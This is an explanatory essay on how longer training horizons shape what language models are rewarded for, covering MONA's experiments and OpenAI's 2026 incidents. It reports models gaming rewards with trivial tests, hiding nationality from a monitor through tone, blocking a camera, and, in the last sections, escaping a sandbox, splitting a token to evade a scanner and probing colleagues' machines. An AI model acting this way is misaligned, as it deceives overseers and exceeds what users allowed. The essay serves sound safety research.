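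Thinking Machines applied this correction in its mathematics runs by weighting each token by the ratio of the two programs' probabilities. The smallest adapter kept pace with full training in those runs, so the correction is at least compatible with stable learning, though the comparison wasn't designed to test it. Each token's ratio corrects only for the choice of that token, not for the chance of having reached that point in the text. Correcting for the whole rollout means multiplying all the ratios together. If each ratio is 0.1 per cent above 1, the product after 10,000 tokens is about 22,000, and that one rollout outweighs all the others. Developers therefore cap extreme weights or drop the tokens that have them, which brings back some of the original error.

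In the last kind of failure, the model is rewarded for bad outputs, which can be hard to notice because the reward keeps rising. If a checker reads only the final answer, a wrong argument that reaches the right answer gets full reward, and training makes every step in it more likely. A learned judge is easier to exploit, since the model can find whatever the judge overrates. DeepSeek gave this as its reason for scoring R1-Zero with fixed rules instead of a learned judge. Rules are harder to exploit, but they make other errors, such as failing a correct solution because the answer isn't in the required box, and they restrict training to tasks whose results a program can check.

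## How a longer horizon changes what a model is rewarded for

orthonormal's essay of 2020 also raised a safety worry about planning. A model that can plan, and whose picture of the world includes the effects of its own words, might manipulate people even though nobody intended it to. Whether training encourages this depends less on how far ahead the loss reaches than on whether the model's output can change what the loss measures.

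### Predicting a reply and causing one

Suppose a shop has thousands of chat transcripts in which a customer asks whether a refund will arrive by Friday. Staff checked their records and answered "No" in 70 per cent of the chats and "Yes" in the other 30 per cent. Customers who read "Yes" always replied "Thanks". Customers who read "No" sent one of five replies, each equally often, including "Thanks".

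The shop could train a model on the transcripts with a loss that covers both the answer and the customer's reply. It could also let the model write the answer, then give it a reward of 1 if the customer replies "Thanks" and 0 otherwise. The table compares a model that gives "Yes" its true probability with one that gives it a higher probability. Both predict the reply as well as possible given the answer.

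| Probability given to "Yes" | Penalty for the answer | Penalty for the reply | Total penalty on transcripts | Average reward on rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.61 | 1.13 | 1.74 | 0.44 |
| 0.90 | 1.64 | 1.13 | 2.77 | 0.92 |

Training on the transcripts doesn't reward the model for favouring "Yes", even though a "Yes" makes the reply easier to predict. The penalty for the reply stays at 1.13 because 70 per cent of the transcripts contain a "No", whatever the model would have written. Extending the loss to the customer's next ten messages wouldn't change this, because those messages are fixed too.

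In rollouts, the model's "Yes" causes the thanks. With the starting average of 0.44 as the baseline, "Yes" gets a weight of +0.56 and "No" gets −0.24 on average, so training pushes the model towards always promising the refund by Friday. The reward doesn't depend on whether the money arrives, so the shop, which wanted satisfied customers, has trained a model to make false promises. This can happen without the model having a concept of deception, because the updates depend only on which word gets more thanks.

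The two kinds of training can become harder to tell apart if the shop later trains on chats that the model took part in. Each round of next-token training still treats its transcripts as fixed, so no update rewards the model for having shaped them. But if the shop keeps only the chats that ended in thanks, that selection acts as a reward, as it does in methods that fine-tune a model on its own successful rollouts.

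### What the training incentive leaves open

An incentive describes which changes training favours, but the trained network may still compute something else. janus, who called pretraining consequence-blind, notes that a model trained on fixed text could still generalise into making self-fulfilling predictions, although training doesn't select for them. janus knew of no convincing argument for expecting that goal rather than another.

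A model can also learn the same behaviour in a more ordinary way, by imitating people. If some of the shop's staff had promised refunds they knew would be late, just to end the chat, a good predictor would learn to make such promises in similar chats. Human writing includes the words of negotiators, advertisers and swindlers, who chose them for their effect. Base models can already choose the last few words of a line to lead to a rhyme, so a model that imitates persuasive people may also reproduce some of their planning. Next-token training teaches the model to use these tactics roughly as often and as skilfully as the people it copies, whereas rewards on rollouts reinforce whatever works, including tactics that nobody in the data used.

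In the 2020 dispute over lookahead, Krueger and Maxwell disagreed about how reassuring the incentive argument is. Krueger thought the best way to handle the problem was to manage incentives, for instance by training on a fixed dataset. He also worried that a system with a good model of the world might infer that it should try to control the world as well as predict it. Maxwell was less optimistic because training is partly random. If a system that searches for the wrong thing is close to one that training favours, training may produce it by chance. Both concerns are compatible with the refund example, which shows only that a fixed text creates no incentive to steer.

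### Myopia as a safety property

Some alignment researchers have proposed keeping the horizon short on purpose. A myopic system, in their sense, chooses each action for its immediate score and gives no weight to later ones. (The myopic training that Wu and colleagues studied is different, since it blocks feedback from later losses to earlier hidden states.)

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) links one motive for myopic training to Hubinger and colleagues, who analysed how training could produce a model that searches for ways to achieve its own goal and only appears to share its developers' aims. Such a model would behave well now in order to pursue its own goal later. A system that gives later results no weight has no reason to do this. Heath describes myopic training as only a partial countermeasure. Scoring a model on immediate results doesn't guarantee that the model itself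 will be indifferent to later ones.

The practical objection is that a system without foresight is of little use for long tasks. In 2014, Paul Christiano suggested addressing this with approval-directed agents, which act to gain an overseer's approval instead of working towards an outcome. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned a similar idea into a training method and tested it in *MONA* (2025).

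### How MONA divides the reward

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the action at step i to raise the sum of all the rewards from there to the end,

rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T,

sometimes with a discount for later ones. MONA trains the same action to raise only

rᵢ(immediate) + rᵢ(approval).

The second term is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The model can therefore still learn to take steps that help much later, if the overseer can see why they would help.

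The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in an undesired way through at least two steps that work only in combination. It can't prevent a hack that takes a single step. If the shop in the refund example counted the customer's thanks as the immediate reward for the answer, MONA would teach the same false promises as ordinary reinforcement learning. The hope is that overseers can detect a single bad step more easily than a bad sequence, so developers have to keep each step small enough to judge.

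Farquhar and colleagues formalise the difference with a causal diagram of actions, states and rewards. An agent has an incentive to control something if a causal path runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward it is trained to increase. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later state and reward. Under MONA, they run only through the state the action immediately produces, the immediate reward and the approval. The agent therefore still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action, but not to set up higher rewards later.

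### Three tests of MONA

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model, had to write ten test cases for each programming problem and then a program to solve it. The reward for the program depended on how many of the model's own tests the program passed. Another copy of Gemini scored the tests for correctness but was not told to check whether they covered the problem. Both kinds of training used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the program also affected how the model learned to write tests.

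After about 500 updates, the ordinarily trained model was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, it tested only an already sorted list and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Later it settled on programs that always returned the same constant. The MONA model earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on proper tests it had never seen. The pattern held across ten runs of each method.

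In the second test, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any reference to the applicant's nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, while whether the applicant's cash flow was positive or negative predicted it 70 per cent of the time. With a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

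The MONA model ended near that limit. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded it, and the monitor almost never flagged a problem. This model had learned to convey nationality through its tone. When a Welsh teacher's income barely exceeded her expenses, the summary described her debt-to-income ratio as very low, but for an otherwise identical English teacher, it warned of very little disposable income. Changing the nationality on the applications greatly reduced the ordinary model's reward and made almost no difference to the MONA model's.

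In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The model still hid the information, which showed that the monitor was not the cause. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began, and that this shaped the strategies it tried.

The third test, Camera Dropbox, used a simple agent on a four-by-four grid instead of a language model. The agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole, but a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can score twice by first blocking the camera with one box. Farquhar and colleagues varied the number of steps over which the agent optimised its reward, and blocking the camera became more common as this horizon grew. When they required more boxes to block the camera, the agent learned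 to cheat only at longer horizons.

They also started MONA training from an agent that already cheated every time, and the agent stopped cheating. MONA therefore does more than keep an agent from discovering the trick.

These experiments are the clearest causal evidence that a longer horizon can teach a model to exploit its reward, since the language tests used the same models and rewards under both methods. Those tests compared horizons of one step and two, so a single extra step may be enough. But the researchers designed all three settings to include a hack that would increase the reward, so the results don't show how often ordinary training would lead to hacking.

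### Doubts about the overseer

MONA removes the reward for setting up a later hack, but it doesn't by itself make the set-up less attractive than honest work. Filan (2025) pressed this point in an interview with David Lindner, who co-wrote the MONA paper. If the overseer in the programming experiment scores only correctness, a trivial test earns as much as a thorough one, so the reward doesn't discourage trivial tests. Lindner replied that the model didn't start out with a habit of writing them, and that the Gemini judge probably favoured thorough tests slightly without being told to. His team had not run the experiment with a judge that scored only correctness. He considers the imperfect judge a fair stand-in for a person who would find ten identical tests odd without knowing what they were for.

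Richard Ngo had raised a deeper objection in 2020, which Filan illustrates with a model that writes a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph and imagines how the book will continue. If the overseer expects the book to sell well and doesn't recognise it as propaganda for AI, the overseer approves the paragraph for advancing what is in fact a harmful long-term plan. A reward for one step can therefore favour long-term plans that fool the overseer. The theorem about incentives is consistent with part of this objection, since the agent still has a reason to influence the approval. Lindner's general defence is that a hack would have to look at least as good to the overseer as an honest plan, and that the strategies a system is likely to find first will usually look worse. That defence gets weaker as systems get better at persuasion.

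The protection also disappears if the overseer looks at real results. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision that a separate, unchanging copy of the model made from each summary. The agent learned to signal nationality to that copy, and the hidden bias returned. A prediction market could fail in the same way, because traders might predict the high reward without reporting that it came from cheating. In the extreme case, the overseer waits for the final result and scores each step accordingly, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

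### What MONA costs

The overseer's foresight limits the model's. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later judged brilliant. An overseer who couldn't see the point of the move would not have approved it, so a program trained with MONA would have had little chance of learning it. Still, Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval correctly reflects how well an expert would do after each action, perfect MONA training produces an agent at least as good as that expert. The agent may even be better, because picking the best of several actions can take less skill than thinking of them.

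The MONA paper doesn't recommend the method for present systems and advises more monitoring instead. It also doesn't claim that a shorter horizon is always safer or always weaker. In one of its examples, an agent looking one step ahead reaches a total reward of 91 by luck, while one looking two steps ahead ends up with −91.

Heath examined how much of the benefit remains when the overseer is a trained model. Heath took the first two rows of the table from data that the DeepMind team had released for Camera Dropbox, so they confirm the published contrast but don't come from a new training run. The last row comes from Heath's own best run, in which simple classifiers trained on examples of good and bad behaviour provided the approval.

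| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety because an agent that rarely achieves anything has few chances to cheat. Heath's runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. With longer training, the agent might have learned the task or rediscovered the camera trick. The approval in the second row came from a policy that already solved the task perfectly, and developers would not have such a policy for the tasks they most want help with.

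### Long-running models in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) gives one of the most detailed accounts from outside such test settings. It describes an internal model, trained for long-running tasks, that had disproved a geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways to act outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

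In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its user had told it to post results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions asked for a public submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then made the public submission. In another case, it tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it had to solve. When a scanner blocked an access token, the model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them as the program ran. It said in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

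OpenAI paused access to the model after these incidents. The company links persistence to the ability to work for a long time, but it doesn't attribute the behaviour to a particular part of training or compare versions of the model trained over different horizons. Its models were worse at remembering instructions during long rollouts, and the only effect of training it reports is that this model stayed aligned for longer after being trained to remember them. So training on long rollouts can also make a model more obedient, depending on what the developer rewards.

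Rewards could plausibly teach this kind of persistence. Suppose a model attempts a task eight times and meets a blocked connection each time. In six attempts it stops and honestly reports the problem, and in the other two it breaks a rule to bypass the block and finishes the task. If only finished tasks earn a reward, GRPO gives every token in those two attempts a weight of +0.75, including the tokens that broke the rule, and every token in the other six a weight of −0.25. But OpenAI doesn't report whether its training contained cases like this, and a more capable model might find more weaknesses however it was trained.

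Longer tasks also produce more incidents, even if the model's tendencies stay the same. If each action has a 0.1 per cent chance of being something the user would forbid, the chance of at least one forbidden action is about 1 per cent in a task of ten actions and about 63 per cent in a task of 1,000. Task length can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI describes the new model as reacting differently from earlier ones to the same kind of obstacle. But it makes a count of incidents weak evidence of what the training changed.

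OpenAI's incidents are better evidence that the model persists at tasks than that it brought its own goals to them. In both main cases, it was carrying out a task or following an instruction it had read, though not always the one its user had prioritised. A reward at the end of a rollout gives no direct credit for later effects, so if a model trained on day-long tasks pursued an aim for months, that aim would have to come from imitation or generalisation. Neither the incidents nor the MONA experiments test whether this happens.

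OpenAI now uses a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session, because each step may look acceptable even when the sequence does not. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and the company judged those they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model explored its user's other machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to get into machines belonging to the user's colleagues. Farquhar and colleagues warn against also using a monitor's verdicts as a reward in ordinary reinforcement learning. A capable model could then learn to avoid detection while keeping the behaviour, much as the loan model kept using nationality while the monitor found almost nothing to penalise.
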